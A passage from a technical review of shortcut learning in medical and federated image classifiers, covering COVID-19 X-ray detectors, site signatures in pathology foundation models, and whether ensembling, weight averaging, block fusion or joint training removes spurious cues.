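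DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, trained detectors in the same way as these earlier studies and tested them on images from elsewhere. They used two datasets:

| Dataset | Images with COVID-19 | Images without COVID-19 |
|---|---|---|
| Mixed sources | Scientific publications and websites | NIH Clinical Center |
| One region | Several hospitals in the Valencia region of Spain | One hospital in Valencia |

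The detectors trained on mixed sources lost half their predictive performance on the Valencian images. Detectors trained on the Valencian images also did well on new images from the same dataset and poorly on the mixed-source images, although DeGrave and colleagues had expected a dataset from a single region to contain fewer spurious correlations. Even within that region, the positive and negative images came from different collections, made over different periods.

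The researchers checked several other explanations for the gap. Simpler networks showed the same gap, so network size does not explain it. The gap also remained when they counted a Valencian image as positive only if a radiologist had seen signs of COVID-19 in it, which makes a difference in labelling rules a less likely cause.

The researchers produced heatmaps to find out which marks the detectors used, then edited the highlighted parts of the images. These parts often included the letters or tokens that mark the left or right side of the body, whose style differed between the sources. In one test, the researchers swapped these markers between a positive and a negative image. The predicted log-odds of COVID-19 rose by 13.85 for the negative image and fell by 5.63 for the positive one, which means the odds rose by a factor of about a million and fell by a factor of about 280.

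The researchers compared each change with the effects of exchanging 1,000 random patches of the same size. The markers had significantly larger effects, so it is unlikely that the editing itself confused the detector. Moving a negative patient's shoulders to the top of the image, where they tended to be in the positive images, raised the log-odds by 6.57. These figures come from individual images, so they show that the detectors used the markers but not how many errors the markers caused.

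DeGrave and colleagues also trained a separate network to make negative images look positive and positive images look negative. The network changed the markers and the edges of the images, but it also changed how opaque the lungs looked, which is a real sign of COVID-19. The images therefore contained genuine signs of disease that a detector could have learned.

The external test may also have missed some shortcuts. For example, the patients' position in the image differed between positive and negative cases in a similar way in both datasets. DeGrave and colleagues conclude that only a minority of the detectors' performance came from signs of disease, since half of it disappeared in the external test and some of the rest may also have come from shortcuts. How much of the rest came from shortcuts is unknown.

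Ben Ahmed and colleagues found even larger losses in models that distinguished COVID-19 from other kinds of pneumonia. They had cropped their images to the area around the lungs, which should have removed most text and markers.

| Source of COVID-19 images | Source of other pneumonia images | AUC, same sources | AUC, other sources |
|---|---|---|---|
| A hospital in Germany | NIH | 1.00 | 0.38 |
| Valencia region | Valencia region | 0.96 | 0.63 |

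An AUC of 0.38 is worse than guessing, which suggests that some cue was associated with the opposite label at the new sites. The Valencian model did better, but its AUC still fell from 0.46 above chance to 0.13 above chance. Images cropped to the lungs can evidently still contain such cues.

These detectors are an extreme case of isolated training. A single hospital's data might have an equally strong link between source and diagnosis if the hospital added its COVID-19 cases to an old archive of healthy patients, but not if it scanned all its patients on the same machines during the same months.

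### Smaller losses and other causes

The loss can be much smaller when a hospital collects images with and without the disease in the same way. In *A retrospective study of deep learning generalization across two centers*, Menéndez Fernández-Miranda, Marqués Fraguela and colleagues (2024) trained a COVID-19 detector on 300 X-rays from one Spanish hospital. Half the patients had COVID-19, and every image came from the same model of Fujifilm machine. They tested the detector on images from three kinds of machine at a second hospital.

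| Machine at the second hospital | Fall in AUC from the first hospital |
|---|---|
| The same Fujifilm model | 0.098 |
| Carestream | 0.189 |
| General Electric | 0.335, to the level of guessing |

With the same machine, the detector still worked, though less well. The General Electric machine uses a different kind of formula from the other two to convert X-rays into brightness, and the detector failed completely on its images.

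The type of machine could not have been a shortcut here, because it was the same for every training image. Unfamiliar images better explain the extra drops in performance on other machines, as with the brightened line in Nagarajan and colleagues' experiment. A model can therefore do no better than chance at another hospital without having learned a cue based on the machine. The exact sizes of the drops are uncertain because each test set contained only 94 images.

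A model can also do worse on new patients at its own hospital. Shenouda, Whitney and colleagues (2024), in *Impact of retraining and data partitions on the generalizability*, studied a COVID-19 detector from the University of Chicago. Its AUC was 0.76 on the original test patients but 0.67 on later patients from the same institution. This drop of 0.09 is about as large as the one Zech and colleagues found when they moved the Mount Sinai model to NIH. Earlier checks of age, sex, immunisation, disease severity and imaging equipment had not explained the Chicago drop.

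Shenouda and colleagues suspected the original data split had been lucky. They resampled the training and validation patients 200 times and retrained the model each time. The average AUC was 0.71 on the original test patients and 0.66 on the later ones, so the gap narrowed to 0.05.

Luck plausibly explains part of the fall, but the experiment does not settle this. None of the 200 new models reached 0.76 on the original test. The researchers also sampled with replacement, so each new training set contained duplicates and fewer distinct patients, which alone could have lowered the scores. Still, a fall of 0.09 in a single trained model is weak evidence of a hospital-specific shortcut unless the researchers repeat the training or test the cue directly.

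### Hospital signatures in foundation models

A hospital with few labelled images can now use a foundation model instead of training a whole network. A foundation model is a large network that another organisation has pretrained on a huge collection of images, usually without labels. The hospital leaves this network unchanged and trains only a small classifier on its features. That classifier can still learn a shortcut if the features reveal where or how an image was made.

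Researchers have studied this most closely in pathology, where laboratories cut, stain and scan tissue in slightly different ways. *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences* (de Jong, Marcus and Teuwen, 2025) tested ten foundation models on 2,000 small images of tissue from five medical centres. A linear classifier trained on the models' features identified the centre with 93% to 99% accuracy, but identified which of five types of cancer was present with only 69% to 83% accuracy. Some of the images may not have contained enough information to identify the cancer.

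In 2026, researchers from BIFOLD, a Berlin research institute, and their partners published PathoROB, a larger test with about 100,000 images from 34 centres. They could identify the hospital an image came from with 88% to 98% accuracy, using the features of 20 foundation models. Grisi, van der Laak and Litjens (2026) also tested 20 models in *A distributional robustness margin for pathology foundation models*. They identified the centre with a balanced accuracy of 91% to 100% on Camelyon, a collection of lymph-node images.

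Foundation models for radiology contain similar information. *Medical foundation models converge less under label supervision* (2026) predicted where chest X-rays came from and compared the results with those from always guessing the most common source.

| What the classifier had to identify | Accuracy from the features | Most common answer |
|---|---|---|
| Manufacturer of the scanner, out of 15 | 85.7% | 31.9% |
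| Institution, out of 37 | 46.6% | 20.3% |

The institutions were harder to identify than the hospital systems in Zech and colleagues' study, but there were far more of them, and this classifier used features from an existing model instead of a network trained to identify institutions.

A network can pick up these signatures without medical pretraining. Grisi and colleagues also tested a network pretrained on ordinary photographs, and its features identified the centre with 91% balanced accuracy. *Site Is Decodable Before Pretraining* (2026) reports that even features from networks with no pretraining can identify a brain scan's site. It notes that "site" includes the people each centre recruited as well as its equipment, so some of what identifies a hospital may be real differences between patients.

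### From signature to error

A classifier may ignore such a signature, so *Auditing Liver Fibrosis Staging under Scanner Shift* (2026) measures separately how well the features identify the scanner and how well the classifier works elsewhere. In pathology, several studies have also tested whether the signatures cause mistakes.

De Jong and colleagues looked at the images nearest to each other in a model's feature space. Their robustness index counts the 50 nearest neighbours of every image and divides

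(neighbours with the same type of cancer) / (neighbours from the same centre).

Of the ten foundation models, only Virchow2 had an index above 1, at 1.2. Phikon-v2's was 0.74. The study also examined the errors of a classifier that gives each image the most common label among its nearest neighbours. If centre had no influence, about 20% of the neighbours responsible for an error would come from the same centre as the misclassified image. For Phikon-v2, over 95% of the closest of these neighbours did. This links the errors directly to the centre, at least for a classifier that works by similarity.

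Grisi and colleagues compare distances instead of counting neighbours. For each image, let D be the average distance to the five nearest images that have the same diagnosis but come from another centre. Let H be the average distance to the five nearest images from the same centre that have a different diagnosis. The margin is

(H − D) / (H + D).

The margin is positive when sharing a diagnosis brings images closer together than sharing a centre does. On Camelyon, the typical margin was positive for 13 of the 20 models and negative for the other seven. Even Virchow2, which tied for the highest typical margin, had a margin of zero or below on 12.9% of the images. For Hibou-L, which had the lowest typical margin, that share was 99.3%.

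The researchers then trained linear classifiers on data in which they gradually strengthened the link between centre and diagnosis. Foundation models with higher margins lost less performance. The rank correlation between margin and resistance to the shortcut was 0.88 to 0.93 on test images from familiar centres and 0.64 to 0.85 on images from new ones. The weaker correlation at new centres makes sense because unfamiliar images also lower performance.

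This fits Kim and colleagues' finding that a patient characteristic tended to matter more when it was strongly linked to the diagnosis, because Grisi and colleagues deliberately linked centre strongly to diagnosis.

Carretero, Meseguer and colleagues (2026), in *Do Center Biases Propagate?*, found the same pattern when classifying whole slides instead of small patches. They used six foundation models and four cancer image datasets, each from two centres. They kept the number of training slides fixed and raised the correlation between centre and diagnosis, measured by Cramér's V, from 0 to 1. When there are two equally common diagnoses and two equally common centres, V is |2g − 1|, where g is the cue agreement, so Alice's cue agreement of 95% would give a V of 0.90.

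The test slides always had a correlation of 0. Accuracy fell as the correlation in training rose, and for most models it fell a lot. The best foundation model, CONCH, had a balanced accuracy of 85.0% with one standard type of slide classifier, averaged over all correlation levels and all four datasets. The worst, KAIKO, had 67.3%. This average reflects both robustness and general ability, so a model with a low score did not necessarily rely more on the centre.

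BIFOLD describes one such failure, in which a classifier confidently labelled clearly malignant tissue as normal because the sample came from a hospital that the classifier had learned to associate with healthy tissue.

### Removing the signature

One common correction, ComBat, adjusts the features so that their averages and spreads match across centres. Carretero and colleagues tested it on 48 combinations of foundation model, slide classifier and dataset. ComBat lowered the overall score in 34 and raised it in the other 14, with an average change of −0.63 percentage points. It often helped on lymph-node slides but almost always hurt on one set of breast-cancer slides.

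The correction matches only averages and spreads, so it may leave other traces of the site. *Site Is Decodable Before Pretraining* cites work in which a linear classifier could still identify the site afterwards. The correction can also remove signs of disease. If nearly all the malignant slides come from one centre, the average difference between the centres is partly a difference between malignant and healthy tissue. If centre and diagnosis coincide completely, their effects cannot be separated using the data.

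Editing the images has not solved the problem either. *Dataset-Specific Encoding of Image Content Underlies Cross-Dataset Failure* (2026), a study of foundation models for brain scans, cites evidence that processing pathology images does not remove the patterns that reveal which hospital they came from.

Further training of the foundation model itself looks more promising. *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* (2026) trained pathology models to be less sensitive to staining and scanners. It measured the result with PathoROB's version of the robustness index, which considers only neighbours that share either the diagnosis or the centre, but not both, and gives the proportion, from 0 to 1, that share the diagnosis. The index rose for every model, by 0.048 to 0.366, and most models ended up near 0.9. The features lost only a little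 of their ability to distinguish tissue classes. A higher index means the diagnosis has more influence on which images a model treats as similar, but it does not measure accuracy at a new hospital.

*Impact of tissue staining and scanner variation* compared seven models on 14 types of soft-tissue tumour. Even the best were 6% to 10% less accurate on slides stained by other institutions, though this was much smaller than the COVID-19 detectors' loss. Adding a few of these slides to the classifier's training data removed much of the gap, but a hospital that trains alone has none to add.

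## Does combining separately trained models remove the shortcut?

Combining separately trained models can weaken their shortcuts if the models rely on different cues, but if they rely on the same cue, the combined model will usually rely on it too. The outcome also depends on how the models are combined. The table lists four methods, with the sizes Tang and colleagues give for five clients using ResNet-18 networks.

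| Method | How it works | Size of the result |
|---|---|---|
| Ensemble | Run every client's model and average the outputs | 213 MB |
| Weight averaging | Average the models' weights once | 43 MB |
| Distillation | Train one new model to imitate the ensemble | 43 MB |
| Block fusion | Join the clients' networks block by block, with more training after each exchange | 55 MB with four blocks |

### Adding Alice's and Bob's models together

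As before, Alice's model gives a picture log-odds of 1.73c + 2.94a, where c is +1 if the shape points to "bird" and −1 if not, and a is +1 for forest and −1 for shore. Bob's gives 1.73c + ln(q/(1 − q))a, where q is the cue agreement in his silo. An ensemble that adds the two gives

3.47c + [2.94 + ln(q/(1 − q))]a.

Averaging the two predicted probabilities would give the same answers, because with two models and two classes the average exceeds 50% exactly when the sum of the log-odds is positive.

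| q | Weight on shape | Weight on background | Alice's model on the pool | Ensemble on the pool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 3.47 | 0 | 50% | 85% |
| 50% | 3.47 | 2.94 | 72.5% | 85% |
| 70% | 3.47 | 3.79 | 82.5% | 82.5% |
| 90% | 3.47 | 5.14 | 92.5% | 92.5% |

At q = 5%, the two background weights cancel, so the ensemble classifies pictures by shape. At q = 90%, they add up (2.94 + 2.20) and the shortcut remains. The ensemble then scores well on the pool but misclassifies every picture with a misleading background.

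In the third row, the ensemble follows the background even though the shape is right more often on the pool. This happens when q is between about 63% and 75%. Log-odds rise steeply as cue agreement approaches 100%, so Alice's strong evidence from the background outweighs Bob's weak evidence.

Cancellation also requires the clients to be balanced. Suppose four photographers have silos like Alice's and one has a silo like Bob's at q = 5%. The five models together put a weight of 8.67 on the shape and 8.83 on the background, so the ensemble follows the background. It scores 77% on the pool, compared with 85% for the shape alone.

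One overconfident model can have the same effect. If long training multiplied all of Alice's log-odds by 3.9 or more, her model would dominate the ensemble at q = 5%, and the ensemble's predictions would again follow the background.

An ensemble can't use a core feature that none of its members learned. If Alice's and Bob's models used only the background, their log-odds at q = 5% would sum to zero for every picture, and the ensemble would do no better than chance.

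### When two wrong models give a right answer

With two classes, an ensemble of two models can be right only if at least one of them is. With three or more classes, it can be right when both are wrong. Lin, Tan and colleagues (2023), in *Spurious Feature Diversification Improves Out-of-distribution Generalization*, illustrate this with dogs, cows and camels. In their imaginary training data, dogs are black and stand on floors, cows have dotted fur and stand on grass, and camels are brown and stand on sand. One model uses shape and background, and the other uses shape and fur. Both then classify a brown dog on grass:

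| Model | Score for dog | Score for cow | Score for camel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shape and background | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0 |
| Shape and fur | 0.4 | 0 | 0.6 |
| Average | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.3 |

The models make different mistakes but respond to shape in the same way, so averaging their predictions gives the right class. Each model still uses its own cue, but the ensemble relies on more cues, which are less likely to favor the same wrong class at once.

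In the paper's theory, each cue points to a random class with probability p on new data, and to the correct class otherwise. A model with n core features and s cues has accuracy F(t), where F is an increasing function and

t = [n + (1 − p)s] / √s.

An ensemble of two such models has accuracy F(√2 · t) if the models have no features in common, but only F(t) if they use exactly the same ones. The theory agrees with the two-silo example that the gain disappears when the models share their cues.

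When two models each have two core features and three cues of their own, the paper's formulas at p = 0.9 give an error of 8.1% for each model and 2.7% for the ensemble. Counting the cases directly gives 13.5% for each model, which would make the gain larger. However, the ensemble can be worse than the first model alone if the second has learned no core features.

Lin and colleagues tested the idea on handwritten digits with 32 coloured patches attached to each picture. In training, every patch indicated the digit. The table gives percentage accuracy after the researchers weakened the link between patches and digits.

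| p | First network | Second network | Ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 71.1 | 71.8 | 78.6 |
| 0.80 | 48.6 | 49.3 | 55.3 |
| 0.90 | 26.0 | 26.6 | 29.3 |

The gain shrank as the cues became less reliable. When the pictures had only one coloured cue, both networks learned it and the ensemble gained little.

Both networks trained on the same data and differed only in their random starting weights, so the experiment does not show how much cues differ between real silos. Hospitals may have different scanner marks, whose effects could cancel out when the models are combined. But many hospitals use chest drains, so their models might all learn to rely on the drains.

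### Averaging the weights once

For a linear model, such as the log-odds formula for Alice and Bob, averaging the weights gives the same answers as averaging the outputs. This is not true of a deep network, where each layer works on the output of the one before.

Lubana, Bigelow and colleagues (2022), in *Mechanistic Mode Connectivity*, asked whether networks that use different features can be joined in weight space. Let θ₁ and θ₂ be the weights of two networks. The straight path between them consists of the networks with weights

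(1 − t)θ₁ + tθ₂, for t from 0 to 1,

and simple weight averaging gives the network at t = ½. If the loss along the path rises above a straight line between the losses at its two ends, there is a barrier, and the averaged network may be much worse than either original.

In one experiment, researchers added a small box to CIFAR-10 pictures, whose position indicated the class. They trained some networks on pictures with the box and others on pictures without it. There was a barrier of higher loss on the straight path between the weights of networks that relied on the box and those that ignored it. The barrier remained after the researchers reordered the hidden units, so the networks didn't simply hold the same features in a different order. A curved path without a barrier existed, but finding it takes further training on data, so a server can't find it by averaging the networks' weights.

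This suggests that weight averaging may fail when the models rely on different features, which is also when an ensemble helps most. But the experiment compared a network that used a cue with one that did not, rather than two networks that used different cues. Lubana and colleagues also allow for exceptions, especially when the features are similarly complex.

Hess, van de Ven and Tuytelaars (2025), in *Forgetting of task-specific knowledge in model merging-based continual learning*, compared two cues. They trained a network on CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes, then made two copies and trained each further on pictures, only half of which had a small patch indicating the class. In one version, the patch indicated the class by its colour for the first copy and by a pattern of grey noise for the second. In another, it indicated the class by colour for both copies. Because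 half the pictures had no patch, the networks also had to use the photographs.

The researchers then averaged the two copies' weights. They repeated the experiment with the training pictures split into thirds, one for the original network and one for each copy, which is closer to separate silos. The table gives accuracy in per cent on test pictures that all had the correct coloured patch.

| Training pictures | Cues of the two copies | Colour-trained copy | Averaged network |
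|---|---|---|---|
| Same for both copies | Different | 98.6 | 65.0 |
| Same for both copies | Same | 98.5 | 96.7 |
| Separate thirds | Different | 91.0 | 54.7 |
| Separate thirds | Same | 90.8 | 90.2 |

Averaging removed most of the benefit of a cue that only one copy had learned, but almost none of the benefit of a shared cue. In the two experiments with different cues, the averaged networks scored 60.9% without patches when the copies had trained on the same pictures, and 43.2% when they had trained on separate thirds. The coloured patch therefore still added about 4 points in the first experiment and about 11 in the second. Hess and colleagues did not test patches that pointed to the wrong class, so these figures don't show how often the remaining reliance on patches would cause mistakes.

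The averaged networks kept their accuracy on plain photographs, so those images showed no sign of a harmful barrier. The networks' common starting point probably helped, as it did in McMahan and colleagues' digit experiment. In one-shot federated learning, a server could give every client the same starting network, ideally one that already recognises the objects.

The theory of Lin and colleagues helps explain why shared cues survive. In their simplified network, a feature that both models use counts twice as much in an output ensemble as a feature that only one uses. With weight averaging it counts four times as much, because the shared feature is stronger in both the feature-extracting part and the classifier. Both methods therefore strengthen a shortcut such as the background if the models share it, just as they strengthen a useful shared feature such as shape.

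They also found that overconfidence matters in practice. They averaged the weights of CLIP, a model pretrained on pictures and captions, with those of a copy trained further on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. On five altered versions of ImageNet, the average scores were 58.1% for the original, 53.8% for the copy and 63.0% for the averaged model. On one of the five, the copy was right 37% of the time, but its average confidence was above 70%. Training the copy with methods that limit confidence raised the averaged model's average score to 64.9%.

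### How long the clients train

Another study of weight averaging, *Are we Merging the Right Models?* (2026), examined language models trained for different lengths of time on separate tasks. It splits the error of the merged model into parts. For an average of M predictions, the usual form of this split is

expected squared error = bias² + variance/M + (1 − 1/M) · covariance.

Bias is the error in the average prediction, variance is how much the individual predictions vary, and covariance is how much the models' errors vary together. Adding models shrinks the variance term but not the covariance term. Two models that rely on the same cue tend to be wrong about the same images, so their errors have high covariance.

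The study found that long training lowered bias but raised variance and covariance, and that simple weight averaging passed both increases on to the merged model. Discarding small weight changes, or those with conflicting signs, before merging reduced the problem. In the two-silo example, a filter for conflicting signs would remove the background weights at q = 5% but keep them at q = 90%. The study did not involve planted cues, but its findings on long training may apply to one-shot federated learning, where clients usually train to completion.

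### What distillation passes on

A distilled model learns to imitate the ensemble's answers. At q = 90%, the ensemble of Alice's and Bob's models follows the background, so a distilled model that imitates it well would too.

At q = 5%, the ensemble follows the shape, but the distilled model could still learn to use the background if the server's unlabelled pictures resembled Alice's. In her silo, shape and background indicate the same label in 0.85 × 0.95 + 0.15 × 0.05 = 81.5% of pictures, so the background would match the ensemble's answer that often. A network can learn to rely on an easy cue that agrees this well, even when the shape matches every answer. The server can reduce this risk by using pictures in which shape and background are unrelated.

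Retraining a combined model on a few clean pictures might not remove a shortcut either. Lubana and colleagues trained networks on pictures of which 60% had the box cue, then continued training them on 2,500 pictures without boxes. With small training steps, accuracy on clean test pictures was 75.8%, which doesn't reveal the shortcut. But when the researchers kept the box and replaced the photograph with one from a random class, the networks still gave the class indicated by the box 90.1% of the time.

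Their own method pushes the weights across a barrier and makes the features of pictures with and without the box more alike. It lowered that figure to 8.75%, about the level of guessing, with 74.1% accuracy on clean pictures. The method needs both clean pictures and pictures with the cue, and a server may have neither.

### Fusing networks block by block

Tang and colleagues' method, FuseFL, combines the clients' networks during training. It divides each network into blocks of one or more layers and proceeds as follows:

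1. Each client trains a complete network on its own silo.
2. The clients share their first blocks. Every client places all of these blocks side by side and freezes them, so their weights no longer change.
3. Each client adds an adapter, a small layer that merges the blocks' outputs into a form the next block can use.
4. Each client retrains the adapter and the rest of its network on its own silo.
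5. The clients repeat steps 2 to 4 for the second block, and so on until they have fused the whole network.

Placing five blocks side by side would make the network much larger, so each client trains a narrower block. With M clients, dividing the width of every layer by √M keeps the total size roughly constant, because the number of weights in a layer grows with the square of its width.

Each client sends each block once, so the total traffic is about the same as sending one complete model. But a network with four blocks needs four rounds of exchange, and the clients continue training after receiving one another's blocks. The clients therefore no longer train in isolation, although Tang and colleagues call the method one-shot.

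They argue that the other clients' blocks let the core features through but filter out a local cue, because those clients did not train on it. The two-silo example suggests a limit to this argument. At q = 5%, Bob's model also relies on the background, so his blocks would probably pass on information about it. Alice trains the later blocks on her own pictures, where the background is still the better evidence, so training would still favour it. Even blocks from a client that never encountered a cue might let it through, since early layers often respond to general edges and colours.

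### How the methods compare on CIFAR-10

Tang and colleagues divided CIFAR-10 among five clients with a Dirichlet split, in which a lower α gives more uneven class mixes. The table gives accuracy in per cent. DENSE was the best of the distillation methods, which work with little or no real data on the server.

| Method | α = 0.1 | α = 0.3 | α = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-shot weight averaging | 23.9 | 27.7 | 43.7 |
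| DENSE | 50.3 | 59.8 | 62.2 |
| Ensemble | 57.5 | 77.4 | 79.9 |
| FuseFL, four blocks | 73.8 | 84.6 | 81.2 |

Weight averaging and the ensemble both combine models that clients trained in isolation, yet their scores differ by 34 to 50 points, so isolation can't explain most of weight averaging's poor result. The ensemble is a better baseline for judging how much isolation lowers scores.

Isolated models can also be useful together, as the ensemble scored high while single clients in the planted-shape experiment scored only 27% to 42%. Much of this gain probably comes from label skew, because one client's model can recognise classes that are rare in another's silo.

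FuseFL beats the ensemble by 16 points at α = 0.1 but by only 1 point at α = 0.5. With eight blocks, it scored 75.0% at α = 0.5, below the ensemble. The ensemble also did better on most splits of two datasets with more classes, even against the best of the three FuseFL versions:

| Dataset | α | Ensemble | Best FuseFL version |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 0.1 | 35.7 | 36.9 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.3 | 49.4 | 45.1 |
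| CIFAR-100 | 0.5 | 53.4 | 49.3 |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 0.1 | 30.9 | 29.3 |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 0.3 | 39.4 | 33.0 |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 0.5 | 45.8 | 34.3 |

Tang and colleagues suggest that the classes in these datasets differ more, which leaves fewer core features for clients to share. Another possible explanation is that the narrower networks may lack the capacity to distinguish 100 or 200 classes. The results are mixed for 50 clients, whose networks must be even narrower. On CIFAR-10, the ensemble scored 55.6% and the best FuseFL version scored 42.2%. On SVHN, a dataset of house-number images, the ensemble scored 55.0% and FuseFL with two blocks scored 72.3%.

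Tang and colleagues treat the ensemble as an upper limit for distillation, but their results include an exception. DENSE scored 59.3% on SVHN with 50 clients, about 4 points more than the ensemble.

### Does fusion filter out a planted cue?

The planted-shape experiment tests the claim about cues more directly. Tang and colleagues also ran it on combined models, with shapes in one or two of the five silos and none in the test pictures. The first two rows repeat the results without shapes.

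| Clients with shapes | Method | α = 0.1 | α = 0.3 | α = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Ensemble | 57.5 | 77.4 | 79.9 |
| None | FuseFL, four blocks | 73.8 | 84.6 | 81.2 |
| One | Ensemble | 52.8 | 74.9 | 73.5 |
| One | FuseFL, four blocks | 56.0 | 78.4 | 80.5 |
| Two | Ensemble | 52.7 | 68.4 | 75.8 |
| Two | FuseFL, four blocks | 54.8 | 67.5 | 73.0 |

Tang and colleagues conclude that FuseFL beats the ensemble in every case and defends better against the shapes. The first claim is true only if one chooses the best number of blocks for each case. With four blocks, FuseFL did worse than the ensemble in two of the six cases with shapes. With two blocks, it scored 82.6% in the last column with two affected clients, but only 44.0% at α = 0.1 with one affected client.

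The second claim has less support. If FuseFL filtered out the cue, the shapes should lower its accuracy less than the ensemble's. With four blocks, the shapes lowered FuseFL's accuracy more than the ensemble's in five of the six cases. At α = 0.1, for example, shapes in one silo lowered FuseFL's accuracy by 18 points and the ensemble's by 5. FuseFL therefore scores higher with shapes mostly because it already scored higher without them.

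The individual comparisons are uncertain. At α = 0.5, the ensemble scored higher with two affected clients than with one, which suggests that chance can move the results by a few points. As with the single clients, the experiment can't show whether either method would follow a misleading shape.

### Are useful features missing or misaligned?

A combined model can do badly even if it contains the features it needs, because its last layer may not use them properly. *Mechanistic Evidence for Preserved-but-Misaligned Representations in Non-IID FedAvg* (2026) tested this explanation. Ten clients trained a small network on CIFAR-10 with 100 rounds of federated averaging. The researchers then froze the network and trained a new last layer on the full training set.

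| Split of the classes | Original network (%) | With a new last layer (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Even | 68.3 | 68.5 |
| α = 0.5 | 63.8 | 67.5 |
| α = 0.2 | 55.5 | 66.9 |
| α = 0.05 | 43.1 | 64.7 |

The network's own accuracy fell by 25 points from the even split to the most uneven one, but with the new last layer it fell by only 4, so most of the information about the classes was still in the features.

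A server is unlikely to have the full training set, so the researchers also retrained the last layer on just 200 pictures, 20 from each class. At α = 0.05, this raised accuracy from 43.1% to 53.3%. The same procedure gave 65.9% for the even split, so a gap of about 13 points remained. The researchers accept that uneven data had also damaged the features.

Another of its tests is less convincing. The original network never recognised a cat at α = 0.05, but the researchers found a small part of it that classified cats with 100% accuracy. They measured this accuracy only on pictures of cats, so a part that answered "cat" to every picture would also have scored 100%.

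The experiment used many rounds of averaging and had no planted cue, so it does not directly explain one-shot averaging, but it offers an alternative to Tang and colleagues' account. If the features survive averaging and the last layer uses them poorly, low accuracy after averaging is not evidence that the clients learned shortcuts. Tang and colleagues' isolated networks showed a similar pattern, since new linear classifiers did better than the networks' own last layers.

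Both explanations could be true of the same network. To distinguish them, researchers could retrain the last layer of a combined model on balanced images in which a planted cue does not predict the label. High accuracy would mean that the model had kept the core features, and low accuracy would mean that the cue, label skew or the averaging had degraded them.

### When each silo contains only one class

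In a silo with only one class, no cue helps predict the label, and a model can give the same answer every time. An ensemble of ten such models, one for each class, would be no better than guessing, because each model would predict its own class with full confidence for every picture.

Repeated averaging also fails when each client has only one class. In *FederatedFactory*, 200 rounds of federated averaging scored 11.36% on CIFAR-10 in this setting, where guessing would give 10%, compared with 89.76% at α = 0.1.

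In the paper's method, each client trains a generative model on its own pictures and sends it to the server, which generates pictures of all the classes and trains a classifier on them. This avoids combining classifiers that were each trained on a single class. The server's classifier scored 84.30%, compared with 94.69% for one trained on all the real pictures. In a second version, the clients exchange generative models. Each client trains a classifier on its own real pictures and generated pictures of the other classes, and the clients multiply their predicted probabilities. This version scored 90.57%.

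However, generated data can create a new shortcut. Suppose one hospital has only healthy patients, another has only patients with a disease, and each hospital's scans carry a mark specific to that hospital. The generative models would probably reproduce the marks. In the combined data, the mark would predict the diagnosis perfectly, although neither hospital's own data contained this correlation. Splitting CIFAR-10 by class does not test this risk, because the clients' pictures all come from the same collection and have no such marks.

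The second version provides some evidence about a related cue, signs of artificial generation. In each client's training data, all the real pictures belong to one class and all the generated ones to the others, so a classifier could identify that class by detecting whether a picture was generated. A classifier that did only this would assign every real test picture to its own client's class. The score of 90.57% on real pictures shows that the classifiers had learned much more than that.

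## Does training across all silos remove the shortcut?

Training one model on all the silos can remove a shortcut if the silos' cues disagree enough to cancel out. If the same cue works in every silo, the shared model usually learns it too. Joint training can also create a new shortcut, because the model can learn to tell the silos apart.

### Training on Alice's and Bob's pictures together

Suppose Alice and Bob train one model on all their pictures, and the model can't tell whose picture it is classifying. The shape points to the correct label in 85% of the combined pictures, as before. With silos of equal size, the background does so in a share g = (0.95 + q)/2, where q is the cue agreement in Bob's silo. The best classifier gives a picture log-odds of

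1.73c + ln(g/(1 − g)) · a,

so it follows the background only if g is above 85%, which means q above 75%.

| Bob's cue agreement (q) | Combined cue agreement (g) | Weight on background | Pooled accuracy, silo not recognised | Pooled accuracy, silo recognised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 50% | 0 | 85% | 95% |
| 50% | 72.5% | 0.97 | 85% | 90% |
| 70% | 82.5% | 1.55 | 85% | 90% |
| 90% | 92.5% | 2.51 | 92.5% | 92.5% |

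At q = 5% and q = 50%, joint training removes Alice's shortcut, and the model classifies every picture by shape. At q = 90%, the model still relies on the background and misclassifies every picture whose background is misleading.

Joint training does better than an ensemble of separately trained models at q = 70%, where the ensemble relies on the background and scores 82.5%. It also does better when there are more photographers of one kind than the other. With four photographers like Alice and one like Bob at q = 5%, the combined cue agreement is 77%, so the jointly trained model relies on the shape and scores 85%, while the ensemble of five models scores 77%.

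The last column of the table describes a model that can recognise the silo, for example from a faint pattern left by each camera. At q = 5%, this model can treat forest as a sign of a bird in Alice's pictures and as a sign of another animal in Bob's. It is right 95% of the time in both silos, yet it classifies by background whenever background and shape indicate different answers.

The usual tests would not expose this model. Of the 1,000 birds in forest, it correctly classifies Alice's 950 and misclassifies Bob's 50, and the results are the same for the other combinations of label and background. Its accuracy is 95% in every group, whether the groups combine label with background or label with silo. The worst-group accuracy of 0% would appear only if the groups combined label, background and silo. At a third site where background and label are unrelated, the model would score 50%, whichever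 silo it treated the pictures as coming from, while a model that used only the shape would still score 85%.

These calculations also apply to the objective of federated averaging, which is the average of the clients' losses weighted by silo size. However, local training between rounds may produce a different model from the one that minimises this average.

### Cues that cancel out

Liu, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Every Client Is an Environment*, tested cancellation with a planted cue in traffic forecasts. They used speed readings from road sensors in Los Angeles and simulated 30 clients with 2,000 examples each. Each client had to predict the average future speed y from two numbers. One was the average recent speed x, and the other was a planted cue,

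s = cₖ · y + noise,

where cₖ sets the strength and direction of the cue for client k. Half the clients had cₖ = c̄ + δ and the other half had cₖ = c̄ − δ. The researchers could therefore change the average strength c̄ and the difference between clients separately.

Over 60 rounds of averaging, the clients learned a shared direction p, made up of a weight on the recent speed x and a weight on the cue s. The researchers measured the model's reliance on the cue by its "confounding leakage", the size of the weight on s divided by the length of p. Leakage is 0 when the model uses only the recent speed and 1 when it uses only the cue.

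With δ fixed at 0.5, the shared model's leakage rose roughly in proportion to c̄, starting from almost zero. The local models, which each client trained alone, had high leakage at every value of c̄. The researchers then held the average, c̄, at 0 and raised δ from 0.3 to 1.5, which made each client's cue stronger. Leakage rose in the local models but stayed near zero in the shared model.

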